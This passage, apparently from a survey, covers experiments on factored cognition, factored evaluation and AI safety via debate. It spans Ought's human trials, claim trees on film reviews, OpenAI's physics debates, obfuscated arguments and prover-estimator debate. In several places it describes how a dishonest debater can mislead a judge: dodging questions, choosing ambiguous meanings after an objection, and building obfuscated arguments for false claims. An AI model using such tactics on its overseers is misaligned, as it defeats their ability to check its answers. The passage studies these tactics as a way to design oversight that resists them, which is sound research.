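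Mosaic also gave each node a budget, as in Ought's taxonomy, but counted it in working time instead of calls. With a budget of 30 minutes, for example, a worker could spend one and a half minutes writing three subquestions, give each of them eight minutes and keep four and a half for combining the replies. The worker has to guess which question will be hardest before seeing any answers.

The budgets left open whether workers should use all their time or return what they couldn't use well. An extra minute spent polishing one answer might be more useful elsewhere, but a worker who sees only one node can't tell. Participants collected proposed norms in a shared document, but by the end of the year they weren't yet consistently agreeing on and following them. At first Ought had also asked participants to hold back, for instance by not opening too many pointers. It dropped these rules to keep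 things simple and let participants do anything the software allowed.

### Limiting text instead of time

The 90-second limit made people hurry, so a worker who had a good idea but typed slowly could fail even if the problem could be divided. Ought came to prefer a character limit, which avoids this.

Under a time limit, a worker can skim a lot of text if they are quick, whereas under a character limit they can think for an hour but read and write only about a short paragraph. Success under the character limit would therefore show that people can work without seeing the whole problem, but not that they can work in short sessions. The hypothesis requires both, and the second matters for collecting many examples of human work to train a model on.

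### Oracles

The main lesson from Mosaic was that splitting a problem takes a lot of time. SAT questions that one person can answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in the tree, about 12 times as long. Participants solved only a few of the questions they tried, because the sessions ended after an hour. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

Ought didn't publish a breakdown of where the time went, but the structure of the work suggests that much of it went to repeating the same steps. One person reading the passage has to understand the question and write an answer only once. An hour of continuous work has room for 40 sessions of 90 seconds, and in each of them someone has to read an unfamiliar question, work out what the person above probably wanted, and write an answer or further questions that a stranger will understand.

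Mosaic's remedy was to add "oracles", participants with unlimited time and full background information. The oracles answered the subquestions that seemed least informative because people could clearly have answered them by splitting them further. This let the other participants concentrate on the parts where splitting might fail.

If each worker asks three subquestions and the tree has five levels, it contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. If an oracle answers two of every three subquestions, only one branch continues at each level. Ordinary workers then handle five nodes and oracles answer eight questions, for a total of 13. With oracles, the number of nodes grows linearly with the depth of the tree instead of exponentially.

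When oracles answer some of the subquestions, a correct final answer no longer proves that a tree of ordinary workers could have produced it. Someone has to decide which subquestions are easy, and one that looks routine may contain the hardest part of the problem. An oracle who has read the whole passage may also give a better answer than isolated workers would, or add relevant information beyond the answer. Failures are more informative. If the workers still fail when oracles have done everything else, the difficulty probably lies in the branch they were working on.

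### What the two experiments measured

Ought estimated that the experiments used about 100 hours of participants' time in total, split evenly between the two apps. It described them as exploratory and intended them mainly to improve its methods. When someone later suggested opening the work to many more people, Ought replied that the setup was still changing from week to week, and that it is easy to keep many people busy without learning anything about the question being studied.

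Ought was reluctant to say whether factored cognition is feasible, but said it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It believed the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But they had needed several rounds of practice on this one type of question to get as far as they did, and the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

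This reading is fair, but the evidence is thin. Participants in both experiments had too little practice, and neither experiment included a comparison group of people working alone. In Relay, skill varied so much that some players couldn't have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so a chain might have failed because of its players rather than the ten-minute turns. In Mosaic, nearly everyone was an expert on the idea being tested, so it is unclear how ordinary workers would have done.

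The choice of tasks limits the results even more. One able person could solve a typical Project Euler problem from the set in an hour, or an SAT question in ten minutes. The four solved relays met the one-session standard, since probably none of their players could have solved the problem in a single ten-minute turn. Neither experiment could have met the ample-time standard, because the participants could already do these tasks given enough time. The experiments could therefore measure what people lose by splitting a problem, but not show any gain over what one person can do with enough time.

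To look for such a gain, Ought would have needed problems that a capable person can't solve even in days or weeks. Testing those would take a great deal of labour, because splitting a problem adds work. If Mosaic's factor of 12 also applied to the amount of labour on larger problems, a task that takes one person a 40-hour week would take a tree 480 hours, nearly five times the total for both experiments. The factor could fall as people gain experience, or rise as the problems get harder and workers have more to explain to one another.

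Ought also concluded, in *What we do and why* (2019), that splitting any task of interesting complexity in this way takes "extremely large trees of work". Oracles could shrink the trees, but then someone had to choose which branches to leave open. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a branch where the division fails. Such a contest is close to a test of whether people can judge an answer in pieces, and in March 2019 Ought switched to experiments on judging answers.

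## Ought's experiments in judging answers in pieces

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces, which it called factored generation, to having them judge other people's answers in pieces, which it called factored evaluation. In factored generation, a participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two answers that someone else has given, say "dog" and "cat", and decides which is better. Participants who can't tell at a glance can ask subquestions, so the work still forms a tree.

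Ought made the switch partly because the trees were so large, and its ways of shrinking them had already turned the experiments into something like a contest over answers. It also had three other reasons. If experts can already answer a question well, there is little point in rebuilding their answers from short sessions. The same is true of answers from AI systems trained on whole tasks in the ordinary way, provided people can tell how good those answers are.

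Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. Solving a Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute or two. Twenty-seven people could split the check, each looking at one row, column or box without needing to see the rest of the grid. If none of them finds a repeated digit and the printed clues are unchanged, the solution is right.

The last reason concerned training. A recorded example shows a model what to do, but training a model that can't copy the example exactly also requires information about which departures from it matter. Suppose a person lists the nouns in a sentence as "dog, park", and two imperfect models return "park, dog" and "dog, bark". The first list is right, because the order doesn't matter, while the second is wrong, though it differs from the person's by only one letter. A judge who compares the two lists can show which departure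 matters, and a developer can turn the judge's choice into a reward. Ought's president, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained that in the terms of Christiano's programme, factored generation corresponds to distillation by imitation, and factored evaluation to distillation by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### A judge and two experts

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, based on a talk Stuhlmüller gave in 2019, illustrates the problem with a patient deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. Many people know more about this than the patient, but they may care only about the score or payment the patient gives them for their advice. One expert advises against surgery because of the risk of complications, and another recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years. The patient can't tell which advice is better. But if two experts summarise ten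 Reddit posts about the decision, the patient can read the posts and reward the more accurate summary.

In factored evaluation, a judge compares answers to a hard question by asking easier questions and comparing the answers to those in the same way, until the answers are simple enough to check directly. If this works, experts who care only about their score will do best by answering the hard question well.

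Ought couldn't easily recruit judges and experts with a large and measurable difference in knowledge, so it created one by letting only the experts read a text. In an example from the talk, the text was the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge had to decide whether the article implied that the plan could have worked. The two answers were that it had fundamental problems and that it could have succeeded if military commanders hadn't opposed it.

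Stuhlmüller showed how a judge could get from this question to something easy to check. The judge asks for the best argument for one of the answers, which is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that people can build a boat out of pykrete. The judge then asks how strong the argument is. One expert replies that it is strong, and the other that certain claims refute it. This leads to two smaller questions, whether the claims would refute the argument if true, and whether they are true. At the bottom of the tree, a judge compares two quotations from the article. One describes pykrete as bulletproof. The other, which settles the matter, says that the presenters built a small boat but doubted that the method would work for an aircraft carrier.

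This is a demonstration with a helpful ending, and the judge asks just the right questions. In the game Ought was running by October 2019, participants had to find the questions themselves. It worked like this:

1. A judge gets a question about an album review in the music magazine *Pitchfork*, such as what the reviewer thinks of the album. The judge may read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words, and so never sees the whole review.
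2. Two experts who can read the whole review each offer an answer. One expert is honest. The other is malicious and tries to get the judge to accept an answer that is plausible but wrong.
3. The judge can ask the experts up to six questions before choosing.
4. Each of these questions starts a new round, in which a different judge has to choose between an honest and a malicious answer and can ask further questions.
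5. A branch ends when a judge chooses an answer without asking anything. The judge above then uses that answer.

Neither expert was allowed to lie about what the review said or where in it a quotation came from. Without this rule, the judge would have had only the experts' word to rely on. But a malicious expert could still quote selectively, for instance by repeating a compliment that the reviewer takes back in the next paragraph.

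Stuhlmüller described the experts' instructions when an audience member asked about incentives. Ought told one expert to be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the other to trick the judge with an answer that would be clearly wrong to anyone who had read the entire article, and rewarded this expert for succeeding. The honest expert got no reward for winning, and Ought relied on participants to do the right thing.

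### No reliable strategy

The experiments of 2018 used about 100 hours of participants' time in total. By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on the game for over 150 hours a week between them, but Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably for questions of this kind.

If people want to use the method to train AI systems that may try to mislead them, judges have to choose the honest answer consistently against a very strong opponent, not just most of the time against an average one. A human playing the malicious expert may fail to think of the best trick, so a win for the honest side is weak evidence by itself that the method is reliable. According to Alignment Newsletter, Ought tried to compensate by giving the malicious expert many advantages that the honest one didn't have.

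Ought had expected participants to develop good ways of questioning the experts once they had rules, feedback and a reason to win. Participants did find some interesting tactics, but many depended on the exact rules of the game or on the texts being music reviews, and Ought wanted strategies that would also work on open-ended questions. Stuhlmüller later pointed out that the examples in his early presentation of factored cognition, such as splitting up a numerical estimate, had hidden a similar difficulty. For problems far beyond the person in charge, the workers are in effect writing general procedures for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seems harder to get right.

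Participants and staff did come up with several general strategies:

- Split each answer into separate claims, then have the experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- Ask the experts how probable it is that each answer is the better one, which parts of the answers are likely to mislead, and what evidence would help the judge most.
- Always ask the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, then follow it.
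- Have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format at the start, then check the two arguments.

In the earlier experiments, workers could ask, as a subquestion, how to divide the problem. Asking for a procedure extends that idea. But the malicious expert also gets to propose a procedure. For example, counting a review's favourable adjectives might sound sensible to a judge who doesn't know that the reviewer is being sarcastic. Someone then has to judge between the two procedures with the same 650 characters.

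Ought thought that each of these strategies had something worth developing, but that none was sufficient. It concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to spend concentrated time on the problem. Shah drew a related lesson in his newsletter, that training the people who oversee AI systems is particularly important. Otherwise he thought the experiments were still too exploratory for any big conclusions.

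Malicious experts also sometimes won because a judge made an avoidable mistake, such as misreading the question. Ought's remedy was ensembling, which means giving the same work to several people and combining their answers, for instance by a vote. Ensembling can't correct a misreading that a cleverly chosen quotation produces in almost everyone.

Size remained a problem in factored evaluation. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 people worked on one tree for more than two months without answering the original question. By then they had asked 42 subquestions and worked on 195 assignments, about nine per person. The rules allow far larger trees. If the judges on the first three levels all asked six questions and those on the fourth asked none, the tree would have 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 rounds.

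An unfinished tree doesn't show whether the judges would have chosen correctly, so Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agreed to explore a single path down the tree and to defer to each other on everything else. A four-level tree then takes four rounds instead of 259. This change also makes the game much more like debate, and the result depends on whether the experts recognise the branch that matters.

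Ought then gave up on having participants discover strategies through play. It decided that its own staff would design strategies and test them in small parts, starting with single-layer trees.

### Claim trees

Ought published the main result of this plan in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* on 11 January 2020. William Saunders and colleagues dropped the questioning and had experts write out a whole argument in advance. The judges only had to say whether each step was sound.

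For each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen film review published under the name of the critic Roger Ebert. The expert then wrote a "root claim" about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false, and this opinion served as the correct answer. The same expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. If the root claim was false, the expert had to build a misleading argument for it. A second expert who had also read the review added rebuttals to each step, using only further quotations.

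Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it, up to 200 characters for each side. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims, and different judges handled different steps. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim and its subclaims, along with rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

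The expert's argument already divided the whole problem into pieces, so the judges didn't have to. The study therefore tested only whether people can check an argument in pieces. In most versions of debate, by contrast, the judge reads the entire exchange before choosing a winner.

Ought combined the judgments by a weakest-link rule, under which a claim tree passed only if every step in it passed. This makes sense for arguments in which each step is necessary, but a true claim fails if judges wrongly reject any one step. If judges correctly accept each sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

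At least four people judged each step, and their probability estimates often differed, so Ought used a rule with two settings to decide whether the step passed. The percentile determined how much weight the most sceptical judges got, and the estimate at that percentile had to exceed the threshold. For example, if four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at a threshold of 50%. With a low percentile, a few doubters can reject a step that most judges accept.

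The experts built 51 claim trees about 51 reviews. Ought analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments of these trees: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. They also explained each judgment in writing.

### Accuracy at each depth

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accept, and accuracy is the share of all claims that they classify correctly. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is the more dangerous mistake when the aim is to catch a dishonest expert. It therefore chose the settings for each depth that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%:

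| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The first two columns each add up to 51 trees and the third to 49, although Ought's description of the data gives 49 for every depth. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

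A more serious problem is that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, then used the same data to measure how well they worked. The depth-0 column shows how much this can inflate the results. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Yet with suitable settings, they appear to have perfect precision and an accuracy of 55%, compared with the 51% that rejecting every claim would have given.

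The settings for depth 2 look especially fragile. Each step had between seven and eight judgments on average, so the 1st percentile is practically the lowest of them. Each tree received about 32 judgments, and roughly speaking, a single one below 23% was enough to reject the claim. The same settings would probably have rejected more true claims if Ought had asked more judges, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low estimate.

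Ought reported three other settings at depth 2 to show how much the results depended on this choice:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At the 50th percentile (the median), judges who had read evidence for and against each step were no more accurate than the depth-0 judges, who had seen none. Even if Ought had fixed its best settings in advance, 34 correct results out of 49 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to 80%.

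Ought found better evidence that the judges noticed something real when it looked at the weakest step of each depth-2 tree, using the 25th percentile of the judgments. This figure was below 25% for nine of the 25 false claims but only one of the 24 true ones. If truth made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven in the same direction would be about 0.6%, though Ought noticed the pattern only after looking at the data. Judges could apparently spot some bad arguments by a glaringly weak step, but the other 16 false claims had no step that looked so bad.

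The results don't show that more levels help. Depth 2 produced one more correct classification than depth 1, from two fewer trees, and Ought said the data didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. Depth 2 even had an unfair advantage, because judges who compared a root claim with its subclaims could see up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges saw at most 400, although some of the extra text was standard wording that carried no information. The most important evidence for factored cognition would be an increase in accuracy with depth, because if a second level doesn't help, there is no obvious reason to expect further levels to help.

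The judges also disagreed widely about individual steps and tended to believe what they read. The average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even for claims the experts had written to be false. The judges all found some of the same true claims obviously true, but never agreed that a false claim was obviously false. This credulity helps explain why the best settings at depth 2 relied on the most sceptical judge.

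### How a false claim got through

To see what had gone wrong, Ought read through the mistakes at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that passed and 12 true claims that failed. (A precision of 0.60 would imply eight false claims, another small inconsistency.)

One of the false claims was, in simplified form, that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The activists were in their twenties, and the reviewer was mocking them as immature. The expert supported the claim with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who saw only these would naturally take the "kids" and "brats" to be high-school students. Anyone who read the whole review could tell they were older, since it mentions, for example, that one is a college graduate. But the hints were scattered across the review,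 and the second expert couldn't fit them into one short quotation.

Ought described such cases with two probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only the quotation should think the claim is probably true, and one who sees everything should think it is almost certainly false. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. To bring the probability down from 60% to 10%, the odds must fall from 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against, a factor of 13.5. Suppose the hints in the review are independent, and each is twice as likely to appear if the activists are adults. Three hints reduce the odds by a factor of only eight, so the judge needs four. If only one fits into the 200 characters for rebuttals, the probability falls only to about 43%, and a judge who is inclined to believe claims may well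 accept this one.

Ought thought a 300-character quotation would have been enough in some of these cases. In others, the relevant context was spread over an entire review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Adding more judges at the same step can't help, because they would all lack the same context.

Another false claim failed for a different reason. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world although China had banned the film. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims shows that the political statement was what the reviewer wanted people to see, though they all sound like support. The reviewer was in fact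 excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

The judges of this step didn't notice that the argument had a gap. The second expert knew what was wrong but couldn't tell them, because experts could only quote the review. Ought found that overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed, as did overly complex steps. It proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words and dividing arguments into smaller steps, but hadn't tested either.

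These cases weaken the comparison with Sudoku. A Sudoku solution is correct if it satisfies every rule, so 27 separate checks are enough. In an argument about a text, every quotation can be genuine and every step plausible while the conclusion is false, because the evidence against it is in a part nobody quoted. Judging may still be easier than answering for someone who has read the review, but not necessarily for people who each see a few hundred characters.

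True claims failed partly because reviewers often imply things without stating them. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing strange scenes and never use the word "avant-garde". One review described a woman who puts up with a racist patient at work, a driver whose pickup truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Together these details convey that the film is good, though no single sentence does. Ought found indirect or ambiguous evidence in six of the 12 failures and hoped that larger trees would help. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of the failures.

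The correct answers weren't always clear either. Ought judged on reflection that three of the nine false claims weren't necessarily false, and that the truth of five of the 12 true ones was ambiguous. So eight of the 21 errors may have been due partly to the answer key. These unclear answers make the judges look worse than they were, and show how hard it is to run such a test even on a one-page film review.

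Ought listed other limitations. Its own employees had written the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had been told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree and might have remembered something useful. Ought tried to avoid this and excluded the judgments of those who said it had happened. The instructions to judges also changed slightly during the experiment.

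The study's goal was also modest. Someone reading at 240 words a minute could finish a 5,000-character review in about three and a half minutes and then assess the claim directly. Depth-2 judging took about 32 judgments per claim and was right about two-thirds of the time. Ought hoped to eventually show that depth-5 trees are more reliable than depth-2 trees, and that judges can assess claims about whole collections of books, but it never published such a test.

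### Why the experiments ended

Stuhlmüller told his audience in 2019 that it had taken roughly six months to find a suitable experiment. He hoped to have "relatively conclusive evidence" within about a year on whether the scheme could work, at least for limited sets of questions. But Ought stopped the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters. In October 2020, Ought (2020) still described factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches".

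Owain Evans (2020) shared the claim-tree results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai later asked there whether this was Ought's final update. The results didn't seem very conclusive to him, and the further experiments Ought had talked about hadn't appeared. He asked what had happened and what it implied about the prospects for making AI safe in this way, but nobody answered.

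Stuhlmüller gave a partial explanation in August 2022, when Ought invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone asked why the organisation was building a product instead of working directly on AI alignment. He recalled that in the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. People could divide up reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't easily tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle", depended heavily on assumptions about the task, and were unlikely to hold for the systems people would eventually use. Building a product gave Ought real tasks to work on. Stuhlmüller regarded its later work with language models as a continuation of the human experiments.

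The claim-tree study illustrates his point. When judges accepted the claim about high-school activists, the cause could have been the judges' isolation, the limit on quotations, or the choice of film criticism, which is full of irony. Two comparisons, neither included in the published study, might have separated these causes. If a judge who saw a whole claim tree at once had done no better than judges who saw one step each, isolation would not have been the problem. If people who read the whole review had often disagreed with the expert about the claim, the task would have been too ambiguous to test anything. Ought suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

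Shah thought the human experiments were never likely to produce a dramatic success. He had told Harth that a small group probably couldn't solve the hardest exercises in an unfamiliar textbook without further tricks, and he didn't think Ought had expected it to. He also thought Ought had chosen tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would be strong evidence against factored cognition.

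That is a good reason not to read much into the missing textbook demonstration. It applies less to the film reviews, which were short and required no special knowledge, and where the experts had already divided up the argument. How much the disappointing results should count against factored cognition also depends on what someone expected beforehand. Suppose a supporter gave clear success by 2020 a probability of 50% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. If they started at even odds, the lack of success should lower their confidence to about 36%. With expectations closer to Shah's, say 5% and 1%, their confidence should fall only to 49%. Christiano had expected good demonstrations within one or two years if people could divide such tasks at all, so the results count against the hypothesis more on his forecast than on Shah's.

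## Debate experiments with human judges

Ought's judges had to think of the questions that would expose a false answer. In a debate, two opponents who know more than the judge look for the weak point themselves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater wrote the code, and the other, the critic, looks for faults. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The author traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one step, saying that the software library it calls behaves differently. The author cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version doesn't match it, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

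A full argument that the program works would be a huge tree of claims. As in the debate about counting primes, the two sides follow one path down the tree, and the judge checks only the claim at the end. Even the debaters may be unable to write out the whole tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation even when a version of it that a human could check is too long to produce.

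Debate therefore works only if a tree of small, understandable steps exists, which is part of the factored cognition hypothesis. The debaters build the tree, so people in short sessions don't have to, and the judge is like a single worker at the bottom of it.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether judges could follow such a path to the right answer. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the work. Two people stood in for expert AI systems, one defending the right answer honestly and the other defending a clearly worse one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because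 the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them with baselines. It dropped this plan partly because debates didn't work reliably even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer with another question. Like Ought, the team wanted honest answers to win consistently, so it set a stricter target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes.

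By the end of 2019, a round of debate worked like this:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
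5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

These limits made ambiguity a serious problem. In a toy example, the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. One step in the argument is that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, this step is true, but the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the step is false, because 7 is the only prime left. The dishonest debater can wait for the objection and then choose the meaning that avoids it. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it, and 250 characters were often too few to specify which.

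The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken at the time the opponent wrote a claim. The copy doesn't know which objection followed, so it can't adapt its answer to it. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team proposed bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the claim in question, or going back and replaying the debate whenever an answer was surprising. Cross-examination helped in several practical examples, and in theory it lets debate settle problems beyond PSPACE.

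A debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further showed another remaining difficulty. Beth Barnes played both sides. She knew that without friction the two had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

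### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) generalises from such cases. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones.

A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime without revealing the factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, by dividing the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into two halves:

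1. No number in the lower half divides it.
2. No number in the upper half divides it.

Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen half again. After about 1,024 rounds, a single candidate is left, and the judge can check whether it divides the number. The chance that the guesses led to the actual factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. In practice, the judge will find the last claim true, and the dishonest debater will win.

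The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test is reliable. But the opponent can reply that this proof, too, must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and every step the judge has time to check looks right in both.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone, because a search for factors looks nothing like an ordinary proof. They worried more about a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater can defend each assertion with a similar split, and after ten rounds the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, exactly one of them false. If neither debater can tell which of the chosen statements are true, every step looks about 99.9% likely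 to be true.

The team thought that debaters could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were not obviously different. The team had written about 30 claims for each of two honest argument trees while expanding less than half of the tree, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The honest and dishonest debaters sometimes disagreed only about whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. If a judge is 96% sure of each of 30 necessary steps, and doubts about them are independent, the judge should be only 29% sure of the conclusion.

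An expert might suspect an argument because it approaches the problem in a way that experience has taught them to avoid. But a judge without that experience can't check the suspicion, and a dishonest debater can claim the same suspicion of an honest argument.

### Why this also affects trees of judges

Suppose isolated judges each examine one step of the 1,024-step argument. If they can't find the mistake and estimate sensibly, each gives their step about a 99.9% chance of being correct. Ought's weakest-link rule would accept the argument, because no step looks weak. Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent gives about 37%, still far too high for an argument that is certainly wrong. The argument is wrong because of a fact about all the steps together, which no judge sees.

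In a small tree, expanding every branch until the mistake becomes obvious would solve the problem, given enough judges per step to avoid false alarms. The full tree for RSA-2048 is far too large to expand. Ought's Most Interesting Branch saved work by having experts pick the branch that mattered, but experts can't identify that branch in an obfuscated argument.

The same difficulty affects amplification, as a reply under *Debate update* explains. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably. Without unpacking the whole tree, people can't always tell the resulting wrong answer from the right answer that a good split would produce. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Debate could still help judges with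 arguments too long for them to read, though perhaps not with arguments vastly larger than the computation used in training.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to address this problem, and it no longer requires the critic to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, answers the question and supports her answer with subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

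Alice earns points by exposing inconsistencies in Bob's estimates. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 80%. If Alice said 30% was too low, she gains points in proportion to the difference of 50 percentage points. If she said it was too high, she loses the same amount.

With the RSA-2048 argument, Bob can say that the number certainly isn't prime, that each half has a 50% chance of containing no divisor, and that exactly one half contains a divisor. These estimates are consistent. Alice has to say whether 50% is too high or too low for the half she picks, but she doesn't know where the divisor is either, so on average she gains nothing from the false argument, even though nobody has found its flaw. When she splits that half, Bob gives each quarter a 75% chance of containing no divisor. His estimates approach 100% near the bottom of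 the tree, where the human almost always agrees with him.

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice can answer all her subclaims correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

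(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. Apart from this margin, an Alice who is right about 60% of questions can earn at most 60% of what a fully honest Alice is assured of. Bob's work is a limited multiple of Alice's, but with q subclaims at each step it includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

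Stability means that if each subclaim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim says that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. Removing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study is overturned with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

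A proof that needs every step is far less stable. If one of its q steps, chosen at random, is false, each step has only a 1/q chance of changing, but the conclusion always fails. So ρ equals q, its highest possible value. Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels in the tree. If each claim rests on ten subclaims and the tree has four levels, such a proof needs 10,000 debates, as many as there are claims at the bottom of the tree, compared with 16 if ρ were 2.

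The protocol fails safely when an argument is unstable. Bob can still defeat false arguments, but he can also defeat true ones, so some correct answers go unrewarded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers verify mathematical subclaims and using the protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The definition of stability in their original preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which three new co-authors found and corrected in the July 2026 revision. The theorem also assumes that the human judgments in the last round are correct, which the OpenAI debates show can be hard to achieve even for a claim of 250 characters.

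### Debates about short stories

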